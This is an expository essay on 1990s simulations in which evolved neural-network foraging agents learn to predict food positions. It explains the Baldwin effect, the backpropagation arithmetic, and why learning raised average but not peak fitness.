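# Evolved foraging agents that learn to predict: how a learning task that differs from fitness can raise fitness

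## What does it mean to be selected for one task while learning another?

Organisms adapt to their surroundings through evolution, which changes a population over generations because some members leave more offspring than others, and through learning, which changes an individual during its life. *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (Nolfi, Elman and Parisi, 1994) described computer simulations in which the two processes worked on different tasks. The simulated organisms, or agents, were small artificial neural networks that moved about looking for food. Only the amount of food an agent ate decided whether it reproduced, but during its life it learned to predict where the food would appear to be after its next move. Offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned. Even so, average food-finding improved more over the generations than it did in populations that did not learn.

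The selection task, here eating food, determines which agents reproduce. During an agent's life, its network trains on the learning task, here predicting the next sensory input.

### Networks, generations and lifetimes

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, each with a positive or negative number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on an output that depends on the sum. In a forager's network, the first units carry what the agent senses, the last ones give its next move, and a layer of "hidden" units connects them. Depending on the weights, the agent may turn towards food, turn away from it, or spin on the spot. The list of weights therefore determines how the agent reacts to its world, and we can think of that list as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight.

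A genetic algorithm, a method John Holland set out in 1975, searches for good lists of network weights by breeding them. The program starts with a population of random networks, lets each one live for a fixed time, and gives it a single score, called its fitness. It copies the weights of the best scorers to make the next generation, mutates the copies by altering a few weights at random, and repeats the cycle. Some versions also mate two parents and mix their genes. The breeding step uses only the fitness score from each agent's lifetime, and the program never identifies which weight was at fault in a bad agent.

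Backpropagation is a much more directed procedure, but it requires more information. It works on one network at a time and needs the correct output for each input. The error is the difference between the correct output and the actual one. Backpropagation traces the error back through the connections to find how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower it, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This method, called gradient descent, changes each weight w to w − η · ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

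In their review *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano (1999) reserve the word "learning" for weight changes that make the individual better adapted. For the foraging simulations, that definition assumes that learning raises fitness. This has to be measured, because an agent could become a better predictor and a worse forager. It is safer to count any change the learning rule makes as learning, whatever its effect on fitness.

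Combining the two procedures puts one loop inside another. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, uses the machine-learning terms "inner loop" for the weight changes within one lifetime and "outer loop" for the change from one generation to the next. A forager begins life with inherited weights, called innate weights. Learning changes these weights as it moves around, while the program counts the food the forager eats. When a forager breeds, the program mutates copies of the innate weights it started with, so its offspring don't inherit the learned changes.

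The opposite arrangement, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired, is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Lamarck. Most biologists reject it. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, add a computational reason to doubt that it could work. To write a learned trait into the genes, an organism would have to reason backwards from the trait, through learning and growth, to the genes that would have produced it, and that calculation is generally very hard. The foraging simulations avoid this problem because their genes are the weights, so a programmer could easily have passed on a parent's final weights. Leaving this out was a choice, and it is why the result needs explaining, since learning helped later generations even though they inherited none of the learned changes to the weights.

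### The Baldwin effect

Learning can steer evolution without Lamarck's help because it affects who gets to be a parent. James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan both made this argument in 1896. Suppose that a skill aids survival, and that some individuals have genes that bring them close enough to the skill to pick it up by practice. Those individuals survive where others die, and the genes that put the skill within reach spread. Then the cost of learning begins to count. A learner does badly until it has learned, and as Nolfi and Floreano point out, it may never meet the experience it needs, or may learn the wrong thing. An individual born with more of the skill already in place pays less of this cost, so over many generations selection favours genes that supply the skill from birth. Biologists call the whole process the Baldwin effect, and the later part of it, in which a trait that individuals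 first acquired by learning becomes innate, genetic assimilation. (The biologist Conrad Waddington arrived at a similar idea in 1942 by way of development rather than learning, and some historians object to lumping his idea together with Baldwin's.)

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the effect as an aid to search. Some traits need many genes at once, and a partial set is useless by itself. Learning makes the partial set useful, so selection can favor it. Downing, a computer scientist, calls the effect very plausible but unproven as biology, and finds genetic assimilation especially hard to reconcile with systems controlled by neural networks. The foragers are controlled by neural networks, so what they learn may not become instinct in their descendants.

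### Hinton and Nowlan's model

Hinton and Nowlan turned Baldwin's argument into a simulation simple enough to check by arithmetic. Each organism has 20 genes, one for every possible connection in its network, and only one wiring of the network earns extra fitness. A gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (learning determines whether it is present). Without any ?s, there are 2²⁰ possible wirings, a little over a million. Because a nearly correct wiring is no fitter than a completely wrong one, evolution can do little except try wirings at random.

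If some of the genes are ?, the organism sets those connections at random on every learning trial and keeps the good wiring if it finds it. An organism with ten correct genes and ten ?s has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each trial, while one with fifteen correct genes and five ?s has a 1 in 32 chance. Replacing a ? with a correct gene doubles the chance, so organisms closer to the good wiring tend to find it earlier in life and score higher. Fitness now rises gradually toward the good wiring instead of jumping at a single point, although a single wrong gene still prevents success because learning can change only the ?s. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, the learning populations solved the problem after producing far fewer than a million organisms, and populations without learning never solved it. Genetic assimilation also occurred, but it was incomplete because an organism with two ?s left needs only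 four trials on average, which makes selection for fixing them weak.

Hinton and Nowlan's model convincingly demonstrates that learning can guide evolution when no learned information reaches the genes. But it is a poor guide to the foragers, partly because learning in the model is random guessing. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, noted early on that Hinton and Nowlan had used random search and "not learning per se". Backpropagation, by contrast, changes a network's innate weights in a direction determined by the error. Hinton and Nowlan expected the objection and answered that a more sophisticated learning procedure would only strengthen their case. That is right as long as the procedure moves toward the same peak as evolution. If the error comes from a different task, directed learning may move the weights efficiently in the wrong direction, whereas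 random guessing would at least have tried settings in other directions.

The other problem is that the learning task and the selection task are the same. The wiring that ends an organism's search also earns it offspring. Hinton and Nowlan concede in a footnote that their organisms must somehow be able to "recognize" the good network once they have it. This is easy in the simulation because the program specifies which wiring to reward, but an animal has no access to the rule that determines its fitness.

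Nolfi and Floreano identify two further limits. The environment never changes, and mutation and learning can take exactly the same steps, so genotypes that are close together for one are close together for the other. These limits matter less here because the foragers' world keeps the same rules across generations, and mutation and backpropagation alter many of the same weights.

### Why one task for both hides the answer

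Grimmer's own model shows what follows when the tasks coincide. In it, learning moves a network's weights, θ, up the gradient of a quantity L, which stands for the logarithm of a young organism's chance of surviving the moment. Fitness is the sum of that same quantity over childhood:

log F = L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + …

Here θ₀ is the set of innate weights, and each later θ results from one more learning step. A small enough step up the gradient of L raises L, and fitness is a sum of L values, so learning helps by construction. This suits Grimmer's aim of letting innate and learned solutions compete on equal terms, but nobody could use such a model to test whether learning must concern the selection task to be useful.

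The foragers' fitness is the total food they eat, while learning reduces their prediction error by gradient descent. No theorem connects the two, so a learning step that improves an agent's predictions might improve its steering, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

Nolfi and Floreano picture the difference using landscapes. Each point in a landscape is a possible set of weights, and its height is the performance of the network with those weights. An agent is born at one point and moves only if it learns. Hinton and Nowlan's model has one landscape, which agents wander over until they reach the spike. The foragers have two surfaces over the same weights, a fitness surface for performance at finding food and a learning surface for performance at predicting. Backpropagation moves the agent according to the slope of the learning surface alone, but the agent's score depends on its height on the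 fitness surface at each moment of its life.

The experimenter can also measure more when selection and learning involve different tasks. When agents learn the task that selection rewards, improvement over the generations and improvement during life show up on the same scale. It then takes some care to determine how much of an agent's good performance was inborn, how much was learned, and whether evolution has been improving the skill itself or the capacity to learn it. With separate tasks, the experimenter can test both foraging and prediction at birth and again after learning. If later generations predict no better at birth but learn to predict better from the same experience, they have inherited a readiness to learn.

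### Why prediction

Backpropagation needs correct answers, which rules out most candidates for the learning task, including foraging itself. A foraging agent gets no signal at each step showing which move it should have made, and a programmer who could supply the right moves would have little need to evolve the agents. Animals also lack this signal, because natural selection affects whether they survive and reproduce without showing them which actions would have been better.

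Prediction avoids this problem. Before an agent moves, its network receives the direction and distance of the nearest food, along with the move the agent is about to make. The network then estimates the direction and distance the agent will sense next. After the agent moves, what it actually senses serves as the correct answer, and the difference between the estimate and that answer is the error that backpropagation requires. The agent can therefore learn at every step of its life without a teacher. Nolfi and Floreano contrast this with how little information evolution has to work with, since selection receives only one number per lifetime. The senses supply information constantly, and learning to predict is one way to use it, even though it indicates only very indirectly how well the individual is doing or what it should change.

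In earlier work, published in 1990, Elman trained networks to predict the next word in simple sentences. The activity of their hidden units came to group the words into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate ones, although the training data carried no such labels. Learning to predict words had therefore produced categories that were useful for another task.

The forager's two tasks differ, but both concern where the food is relative to the agent and how the agent's movements change that. An agent that can predict the effect of a turn may therefore be partway to turning in the right direction. Researchers came to disagree about whether this is why learning helped.

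### Where the work came from

Parisi and Nolfi worked at the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council in Rome, and Elman worked at the University of California, San Diego. Elman and Parisi were co-authors again on *Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998), a chapter in a handbook of cognitive science.

The pairing of food and prediction predates the collaboration between Nolfi, Elman and Parisi. In 1989, Federico Cecconi and Parisi presented "Networks that learn to predict where the food is and also to eat it" at a neural network conference in Washington. A year later, the two of them and Nolfi published an article on "econets", their name for networks that learn in an environment. Also in 1990, Nolfi, Elman and Parisi issued the first version of the evolutionary study as a technical report from San Diego, three years after Hinton and Nowlan's paper.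 Nolfi and Floreano trace to that year the idea that learning lets evolution explore possibilities close to each candidate for reproduction. The final article appeared in *Adaptive Behavior* in 1994. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi say the difference between the two tasks set their simulations apart, and most other simulations of evolving, learning networks from those years did use the same task for selection and learning.

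## How did the simulated foragers sense, act, learn and reproduce?

Two later papers describe the foragers in enough detail to program them. Nolfi and Floreano describe the network, the order of events and the breeding scheme. Carse and Oreland, in *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, rebuilt the model and published most of the numbers needed to program it, such as the grid size and the learning rate. They warn that some small details may differ from the 1994 version by Nolfi, Elman and Parisi, but their copy reproduced its main results.

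### The world and the senses

The world is a ten-by-ten grid of cells. An agent stands on one cell and faces one of four directions. Each food token fills one cell, and Nolfi and Floreano's drawing shows ten tokens scattered over the grid. An agent eats a token by stepping onto its cell.

At each time step the agent stays still, turns 90 degrees left or right, or moves one cell forward. An agent with food directly behind it therefore needs two steps to turn around. A life lasts 5,000 actions. Carse and Oreland add ten food tokens every 50 actions, which limits the supply to about 1,000 tokens per life.

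Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolution and Learning in Autonomous Robotic Agents* describes the food supply a little differently. An agent visits a series of new environments, each with its own layout of food. A programmer therefore has to decide whether uneaten tokens stay when new ones arrive. Under either rule, the layout changes too often for an agent to gain much from getting used to any one layout.

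The agent senses only the distance to the nearest token and the token's angle from the direction the agent is facing, which Carse and Oreland measured clockwise. It has no information about the other tokens, the edge of the grid or its own position. A programmer also has to choose what happens when an agent tries to walk off the grid, and the simplest rule is to leave it where it is.

The network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the program has to convert angles and distances to that range before comparing them with predictions. One way is to divide the angle by 360 degrees and the distance by 12.7 cells, the length of the grid's diagonal. On this scale, food slightly to the right of straight ahead has an angle near 0 and food slightly to the left has an angle near 1, although the best move is usually the same for both.

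### One time step

The network has four input units, seven hidden units and four output units. Two inputs carry the angle and distance of the nearest food. The other two carry a planned action, which the agent has chosen but not yet performed. Carse and Oreland code the actions as 00 for staying still, 01 for a right turn, 10 for a left turn and 11 for a move forward. Two outputs give the next planned action in the same code, and the other two give the predicted angle and distance.

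Each hidden or output unit adds up its weighted incoming signals to get a sum z. It then passes on 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, which is the usual choice for such networks and turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. One time step runs as follows:

1. The network receives the sensed angle and distance, along with the current planned action.
2. It computes the seven hidden activations and, from those, the four outputs.
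3. The program rounds the two action outputs to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the threshold, and stores the result as the next planned action.
4. The agent performs the current planned action, the one that went into the network at the start, and eats any food on the cell it reaches.
5. The agent senses the nearest food again.
6. If the agent is a learner, the program compares the new angle and distance with the predicted ones and adjusts the weights.
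7. The new sensory values and the stored action become the inputs for the next time step.

A newborn agent has no planned action yet, so the program has to supply one, such as staying still.

Because of this order of events, the network chooses the next action before the agent has carried out the current one, so it can't sense where the current action will leave the food. If food lies directly to the agent's right and the current action is a right turn, the food will be straight ahead when the agent performs its next action, which should therefore be a move forward. A network that responded only to the sensed angle would choose a second right turn and leave the food on the agent's left. To choose well, the network has to account for how the current action will change the food's position, which is also what the prediction outputs have to estimate.

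The network carries only its weights and the planned action from one time step to the next, so an agent that turns away from a token towards a nearer one does not remember the first.

### What the network has to predict

Some of the learning task is simple geometry. If the agent stays still, the angle and distance stay the same. A right turn lowers the clockwise angle by 90 degrees, a left turn raises it by 90 degrees, and neither changes the distance. A move forward changes both. For food at angle α and a straight-line distance of d cells, the new distance is

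d′ = √(d² − 2d cos α + 1)

If a token is three cells ahead of the agent and four cells to its right, it is at a distance of 5 and an angle of 53 degrees. After the agent moves forward once, the token is two cells ahead and four to the right, at a distance of 4.5 and an angle of 63 degrees. On the scale suggested above, the network receives an angle of 0.148 and a distance of 0.393, and the correct predictions are 0.176 and 0.351. A network that repeated its inputs as its predictions would be off by only 0.03 for the angle and 0.04 for the distance. For a turn, repeating the inputs would give an angle error of at least 0.25, so turns produce much larger errors for the network to learn from.

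These rules hold only while the same token remains the nearest. When an agent eats, its sensors switch to another token, and the four inputs contained no information about where that token was. The same kind of switch can happen when new food appears or when a forward move brings the agent closer to a second token than to the first. The prediction error therefore never settles at zero. Better foragers also encounter more of these switches because they eat more often.

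An agent's own behaviour determines which examples it learns from. Floreano and Urzelai contrast this with the more common practice of training a network on a fixed dataset, where its outputs don't affect what it receives next. A forager that spins on the spot gets plenty of practice at predicting turns but none at predicting forward moves. When learning changes how an agent moves, it also changes the examples the agent learns from later.

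### How a prediction error changes the weights

Learning happens once the new sensory values have arrived. With p for the predicted value and s for the sensed value, a standard measure of the error is half the squared difference, summed over the two prediction outputs:

E = ½ Σ (p − s)²

For a weight that connects a hidden unit with activation h to a prediction output, the gradient-descent step at learning rate η comes to

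Δw = −η · (p − s) · p(1 − p) · h

The term (p − s) gives the size and direction of the error. The slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p), is how much the output changes per unit change in its summed input. The activation h is included because a weight's effect on that sum is proportional to the signal passing through it.

Suppose that the network predicts 0.60, the sensed value is 0.50, the hidden unit's activation is 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.2, the value that Carse and Oreland used. Then

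Δw = −0.2 × 0.10 × (0.60 × 0.40) × 0.8 = −0.00384

The weight goes down because the prediction was too high. By itself, this change would lower the prediction for the same inputs by about 0.0007, less than one per cent of the error. But six other hidden units feed the same output, and an agent goes through this procedure 5,000 times in its life.

The weights between the inputs and the hidden units need a further calculation, because nobody can say what the correct activation of a hidden unit would be. Backpropagation works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error from the weights that connect it to the prediction outputs. Let δ stand for (p − s) · p(1 − p) at a prediction output, and v for the weight from the hidden unit to that output. A weight from an input with value x to the hidden unit then changes by

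Δw = −η · h(1 − h) · Σ(v · δ) · x

In the example, δ is 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.024. If v is 0.5, the input x is 0.5 and the other prediction is exactly right, the weight changes by −0.2 × 0.16 × 0.012 × 0.5, or about −0.00019, which is one twentieth of the change in the other weight. Five thousand such changes in the same direction would still add up to almost 1. In practice, the changes vary in size and partly cancel because the network's predictions are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

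Because the formula multiplies by x, the weights from an input of 0 do not change. Learning therefore changes none of the weights from the two action inputs when the planned action is to stay still (coded 00), and changes the weights from only one of them when it is a right turn (coded 01).

### Which connections learning reaches

Each of the four inputs connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to all four outputs, which makes 56 connections. Agents inherit all 56, but learning changes only 42.

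| Connections | Number | Does learning change them? | Do they feed into the choice of action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to hidden units | 4 × 7 = 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden units to prediction outputs | 7 × 2 = 14 | Yes | No |
| Hidden units to action outputs | 7 × 2 = 14 | No | Yes |

Since the action outputs have no training target, the 14 weights leading to them keep their innate values for life. Setting the error of the two action outputs to zero is enough to implement this in code. Nayak and Fox, in *Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, froze the same group of weights when they built a version with simulated robots. They left the task of finding food to evolution, so only the genetic algorithm could change the weights leading to the robot's movements.

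Learning still changes how an agent moves, because the action outputs and the prediction outputs share the same seven hidden units. Learning alters the 28 weights into those units, so the same angle and distance produce different hidden activations, and the action outputs receive different signals through their unchanged weights. For example, if one hidden unit's activation for a certain input drifts from 0.80 to 0.78, and its weight to an action output is 1.5, the sum at that output falls by 0.03. This changes the agent's action only if it moves the output across the 0.5 threshold.

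The network's predictions are useful only for the errors they produce, because no connection carries them to the action outputs. An agent therefore cannot use a prediction of where the food will be to choose its next move.

The 14 weights leading to the prediction outputs therefore affect behaviour only in agents that learn. They appear as v in the second formula, where they help determine which way the weights into the hidden units change. Two agents that forage identically at birth can come to forage differently as they learn, even if their early experience is the same, because they inherited different prediction weights. Evolution can thus change how learning affects an agent's foraging without changing how the agent forages at birth.

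The count of 56 excludes biases. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum, equivalent to a weight from an input that always equals 1. Nolfi and Floreano don't mention biases when they describe the network, and neither do Carse and Oreland. One bias for each hidden and output unit would add 11, bringing the total to 67. Nayak and Fox seem to have used biases. Their network has 88 connections, but they report 101 genes, and the 13 extra genes match the network's 13 hidden and output units.

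Biases could make a practical difference. When an agent without them is standing still with food in the next cell, straight ahead, both action inputs and the angle are 0, and the distance is less than 0.1 on the scale suggested earlier. Unless the weights from the distance input are very large, every hidden unit's sum is close to 0 and its activation close to 0.5. This limits the network's ability to produce a distinct response to this situation, even though the agent is one step from eating. A careful programmer could run the model with and without biases.

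### From one generation to the next

The first generation consists of 100 agents with random weights. Each one lives for 5,000 actions. To plot how performance changes during life, Nolfi and Floreano divide these actions into 20 epochs of 250, each long enough for five supplies of food. The score covers the whole life, and a token counts the same whenever it is eaten.

When all 100 agents' lives are over, the program ranks them by how much food they ate. The top 20 reproduce asexually, each leaving five copies of its innate weights, and the other 80 leave none. In each copy, the program picks five weights at random and adds a random number between −1 and +1 to each. These 100 mutated copies form the next generation.

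Offspring inherit only innate weights, so the program must keep an unchanged set of them for each learning agent. It applies the learning steps to a second, working set, which it discards when the agent's life ends.

If every value between −1 and +1 is equally likely, a mutation changes a weight by 0.5 on average, about 130 times the learning step of 0.00384 worked out above. But mutations don't depend on any error, and the five together change only about one weight in eleven. On average, 2.5 of them fall on the connections into the hidden units and 1.25 on each of the two groups leading to the outputs.

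The program mutates all five copies of every parent, including the best forager, so no agent passes on its weights unchanged. Selection is also severe. If an agent and its descendants kept taking as many of the top 20 places as they could, it would have five descendants in the first generation, 25 in the second, and all 100 places in the third. After a while the population probably consists mostly of close relatives separated by a few generations of mutations.

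Chance strongly affects any single run, so both teams averaged over several. Nolfi and Floreano's curves are averages of ten runs. Carse and Oreland used 20 runs for each condition and stopped each run after 50 generations, which was long enough for the difference in average fitness to appear. Each of their runs lasted 25 million time steps, for a total of a billion across all 40.

### The population without learning

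To find out what learning contributes, the experimenters also bred populations that did not learn. These agents live in the same kind of world for the same number of actions, and the program selects, copies and mutates them in the same way. It never applies backpropagation to them, so each agent keeps the weights it was born with. Its food intake changes from one epoch to the next only because the layout of the food differs.

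An agent with fixed weights can get stuck in a loop. Nothing in the network is random, so the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. If a non-learning agent returns to the same cell with the same heading and the same planned action, and has eaten nothing on the way, it will repeat the circuit until fresh food arrives. Food is renewed every 50 actions, which limits the time lost. A learning agent may escape sooner because its weights change slightly as it moves around the loop.

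Nolfi and Floreano measured the learning agents' performance at birth by recording how much food the agents found in one epoch with the weight updates switched off. They plot the result alongside the figures for the 20 epochs of normal life.

Descriptions of the control network differ slightly. Floreano and Urzelai draw it without prediction outputs, and say that the experimenters added these outputs later to test how well control agents could learn to predict. Carse and Oreland describe a single network with all four outputs, and could switch learning on or off in agents from either population.

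A network without prediction outputs has 42 connections, all of which affect the choice of action, so all five mutations can damage an agent's foraging. In the full network of 56 connections, an average of 1.25 of the five mutations fall on the prediction weights, where they do no harm at birth. If the program altered five weights in both kinds of network, the learning agents would have been born with fewer harmful mutations, which could explain some of their advantage in average fitness. Carse and Oreland's version avoids this problem because both of its populations use the full network.

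## What changed when the foragers learned to predict?

Nolfi, Elman and Parisi found that learning to predict raised the average amount of food a population ate, but the best agents in learning populations ate no more than the best agents in populations that did not learn. They also found that, after the first few generations, the learning agents became better at finding food during their lives. Later generations predicted no better at birth than the initial generation, but they learned to predict better. Some agents that foraged poorly at birth still achieved high fitness because they learned to predict.

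### Food eaten per generation

The main comparison uses the number of tokens an agent eats in its 5,000 actions, averaged over the 100 agents of a generation. Nolfi and Floreano plot this average for populations with and without learning, using ten runs of each kind, so each point on a curve covers 1,000 lives. Only the ten runs are independent, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent lives would be. The agents in one population are close relatives, and a lucky mutation in an early generation can raise all their scores.

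The average rose over the generations in both conditions, and it rose more with learning. The difference was statistically significant from generation 25 onward, out of the 100 generations plotted. A gap may have opened earlier, but it was too small, or varied too much from run to run, to rule out chance.

Nolfi and Floreano draw both curves on a scale that ends at 500 tokens. If about 1,000 tokens arrived in a lifetime, as in Carse and Oreland's copy of the model, even the average learner left at least half of the food uneaten, so there was plenty of room for learning to increase the amount eaten.

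Peak fitness, the score of the best agent in a generation, rose no higher with learning than without it. Ten runs could easily be too few to reveal a small difference, but Carse and Oreland repeated the comparison with twenty runs and also found no difference.

### Food eaten during a lifetime

A lifetime total doesn't show whether an agent foraged equally well throughout its life. The counts for the 20 separate epochs do.

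The first epoch is a poor measure of what an agent can do at birth, because the program changes the agent's weights 250 times during it. The experimenters therefore added an epoch with the weight updates switched off, so each curve in Nolfi and Floreano's plot has 21 points, one from before learning and 20 from the agent's life. The plot has a curve for every tenth generation. Its scale ends at 25 tokens per epoch, or 500 over a whole life, which matches the scale of the other plot.

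In the first generations, agents did not get better at foraging during their lives. They made as many predictions as their descendants did, and the program corrected them just as often, so practice at prediction does not automatically improve foraging. Agents began to improve during life only after a few rounds of selection had changed the innate weights from which learning started. Selection had probably also improved the practice itself, by favouring agents that move about.

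In later generations, agents made most of their gain early in life, and Nolfi and Floreano describe them as performing best in the first epochs. Towards the end of life, the agents lost some of this gain. The program keeps reducing the prediction error for all 5,000 actions, whether or not the agent is still eating well. No gene can switch learning off, and evolution can only choose an agent's starting weights.

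Because the agents improve early in life, they also lose little food while learning. An agent that foraged at half its later rate during the first epoch, a twentieth of its life, and at its full rate from then on would lose 2.5 per cent of what it could have eaten, or ten tokens out of 400. Selection for being born with the skill is therefore weak, which Nolfi and Floreano offer as one reason why genetic assimilation remained incomplete.

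Their other reason is that backpropagation can shift many weights at once in a coordinated direction, while mutation changes a few at random. Weights that an agent reaches in a few learning steps might take prohibitively many mutations to reach.

The test with frozen weights has a weakness, because an agent with fixed weights can get stuck in a loop that even a small, useless change to its weights might break. Some of the difference between the frozen epoch and the ones after it could therefore come from the weights changing at all, rather than from their changing in a helpful direction. An easy check would be to freeze the weights again after several epochs of learning and count the food once more. If the agents still ate more than they did in the frozen epoch at birth, the learned weights themselves would be better for foraging.

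### Poor foragers at birth, good ones later

The lifetime curves are averages over populations, so they don't show differences between individual agents. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi distinguish two kinds of high-fitness agents. Some have high fitness from birth, while others start with low fitness and reach high fitness because they learn to predict.

A made-up example shows how agents that start out worse could still have more offspring. One agent eats 17 tokens in each of 20 epochs, for a total of 340. Another would eat only 8 per epoch with its innate weights, but it learns quickly. It eats 12 in its first epoch and 20 in each of the other 19, for a total of 392. If both were tested at birth with their weights frozen, the first would eat about twice as many tokens. But the program ranks agents by their lifetime totals, so the second is more likely to have offspring.

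Without learning, the second agent would have eaten about 160 tokens in its life and probably left no descendants. Learning can therefore preserve innate weights that selection would otherwise discard. Each offspring has to learn the improvement again, but it inherits the same innate weights, apart from mutations, and learning to predict from that starting point improves foraging.

None of this shows that learners are better off than agents that never learn, because improvement during life only compares an agent with its younger self. A population could come to depend on learning, so that its members were born worse at foraging than non-learning agents and spent early life catching up. They would improve steeply during life but still have no advantage. The equal peaks suggest that something like this happened among the best foragers, where learning let some agents reach a level that the best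 non-learning agents already had at birth.

### Prediction at birth and after learning

Selection never rewarded accurate predictions, and the agents' predictions at birth did not improve over the generations. But after the same learning experience, agents from later generations predicted better than agents from the initial generation, because they had inherited a readiness to learn to predict.

Floreano and Urzelai describe a further comparison, in which the experimenters took agents from the last generation of the populations that had evolved without learning, gave them prediction outputs, and let them learn. These agents learned to predict better than agents with random weights, so selection for foraging had by itself made prediction easier to learn. Agents from the last generation of the learning populations learned to predict better still, although at birth they had predicted no better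 than random agents.

Keeping the learning experience the same is important because a forager's moves determine which examples it sees. One way to do this is to record a single series of sensations and moves and train every network on it. Giving all the agents lives of equal length would not be enough, since a good forager might predict better just because it had more useful practice.

If the examples are the same for every network, the advantage of the agents that evolved without learning must come from their 28 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, because selection had never acted on the connections to their new prediction outputs. The learning populations had evolved with those outputs in place, so their additional advantage could come from the weights into the hidden units, the 14 weights to the prediction outputs, or both.

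Two networks can predict equally badly at birth and then learn at different rates. Nayak and Fox cite Kolen and Pollack's 1990 finding that a network's initial weights strongly affect how long backpropagation takes to reach a solution. Suppose two networks start with the same prediction error. In one, the hidden units already respond differently to food ahead and food to the right, but the prediction outputs combine those responses wrongly, so learning mostly has to correct the output weights. In the other, the hidden units respond almost identically in both cases, so learning has to change them too before the predictions can differ much.

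Nayak and Fox summarise the inherited readiness as learning to predict more quickly, while Floreano and Urzelai write of learning to predict better. These descriptions differ slightly, since an agent that learns quickly could level off at the same error as a slow learner or reach a lower one. Lives here have a fixed length, so a faster learner may also be the better predictor at the end of its life because the slower one has run out of time to learn.

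Accurate prediction did not become innate because an agent doesn't use its predictions to choose its moves, so a newborn gains nothing by predicting well. Predicting well at birth could even be a disadvantage when foraging depends on learning. An agent born with perfect predictions would have no errors to learn from, so its foraging would stay as it was at birth.

### A higher average with the same peak

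Later accounts often describe the 1994 result as though learning had produced fitter agents overall. In their text, Nolfi and Floreano write that the learning populations had "faster and higher fitness values across generations", and Floreano and Urzelai use nearly the same words. Neither passage mentions that peak fitness did not improve. *How learning and evolution interact* (Nolfi, 1999) refers more generally to a beneficial effect of learning on evolution. These statements are true of average fitness, which is what Nolfi and Floreano plot, but a reader could easily conclude that learning had helped evolution find better foragers than it could without learning. Nayak and Fox claim only that the average ability to find food improved.

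An engineer who wants one good controller would take the best agent from the final generation and discard the rest. For that purpose, the simulations give no reason to add learning, which also increases the computation needed for every action. A biologist studying how well a whole population feeds itself would care about the average instead, and would count learning as a success.

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning improved the best result, since only learning populations found the good wiring. If learning had helped the foragers in this way, their best agents should also have done better than the best agents without learning, or at least have reached the same level sooner. An explanation for the foragers has to show why learning helped ordinary agents but did not improve the best ones.

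This pattern can arise without any agent beating the previous best. Suppose a healthy agent eats 400 tokens and one with a harmful mutation eats 100. If half of the 100 offspring in a generation carry a harmful mutation, the average is 250. If learning somehow reduces the number of badly affected agents to 30, the average rises to 310, an increase of nearly a quarter, even though the best agent still eats 400.

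These numbers are invented, but harm from mutation is a serious possibility in this model, because the program mutates five weights in every offspring. The average score of a generation depends on how good its parents were and on how much their offspring lose through mutation. Learning could have improved the parents as a group, even if the best one did not improve, because the program selects 20 of them. It could also have reduced the loss, either by favouring parents whose weights tolerate mutation or by helping damaged offspring recover during their lives. The curves for average and peak fitness are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, so an experimenter has to measure the parents' scores separately from those of their mutated offspring.

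Extra prediction outputs in the learning agents cannot be the whole cause of the higher average and unchanged peak, because Carse and Oreland found the same pattern after giving both of their populations the same network. If only the learning agents had these outputs, the difference could still produce the pattern, because some of their mutations would fall on weights that don't affect foraging at birth. Fewer harmful mutations would raise the average but help the best agent much less, since it probably escaped serious damage anyway.

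## How can learning to predict make an agent a better forager?

Nolfi, Elman and Parisi explained their results by proposing that learning to predict can improve or harm an agent's foraging, depending on the weights it is born with. Agents whose foraging improves eat more over their lives and have more offspring, so after a few generations most agents are born with weights that let learning to predict improve their foraging. On this account, learning to predict does not help foragers in general and becomes useful only through selection. This is consistent with the first generations of the simulations, in which agents practised prediction all their lives but foraged no better for it.

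### Two surfaces over the same weights

An agent's weights set its position on both the fitness surface and the learning surface, so each learning step moves it on both. A step up the learning surface makes the agent's predictions more accurate, but it may raise, lower or not change its fitness.

Learning changes an agent's weights, so its lifetime fitness depends on all the weights it has along the way. Nolfi and Floreano illustrate this with two agents, *a* and *b*, that start with equal fitness but very different weights. Weight changes that improve prediction also tend to improve foraging near *a*'s starting weights, but not near *b*'s. Both agents become better predictors, but only *a* is likely to become a better forager as well, so it is more likely to reproduce.

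Nolfi, Elman and Parisi call this property of *a*'s surroundings dynamic correlation. It concerns how performance changes as an agent learns, so agents in such a region may predict and forage badly at birth, as long as learning improves both. Selection could therefore favour these regions without making newborn agents better predictors. The correlation needs to hold only on average. Nolfi and Floreano still count a region as dynamically correlated if some learning steps there make foraging worse, as happened late in the foragers' lives.

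Agents *a* and *b* could also be close relatives that differ only in the weight from one hidden unit to a prediction output. Suppose this weight is 0.5 in *a* and −0.5 in *b*, and both agents predict too high a value. Backpropagation then lowers the hidden unit's activation in *a* and raises it in *b*. The hidden unit also feeds the action outputs, so two agents that foraged identically at birth begin to move differently.

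### One learning step in symbols

Nolfi and Floreano make the argument in words and a drawing. It can be reconstructed in symbols as follows. Let w stand for all of an agent's weights, F(w) for its rate of eating with those weights, and E(w) for its average prediction error. The gradient ∇F is the list of slopes of F, one for each weight, and ∇E is the same list for E. A learning step changes the weights by

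Δw = −η ∇E

and therefore changes foraging by about

ΔF ≈ ∇F · Δw = −η (∇F · ∇E)

The dot means that we multiply the two slopes for each weight and add up the results. Foraging improves when the sum ∇F · ∇E is negative, meaning that the changes that reduce the prediction error also, on balance, help the agent eat. A region is dynamically correlated if this holds on average along the paths that learning takes through it.

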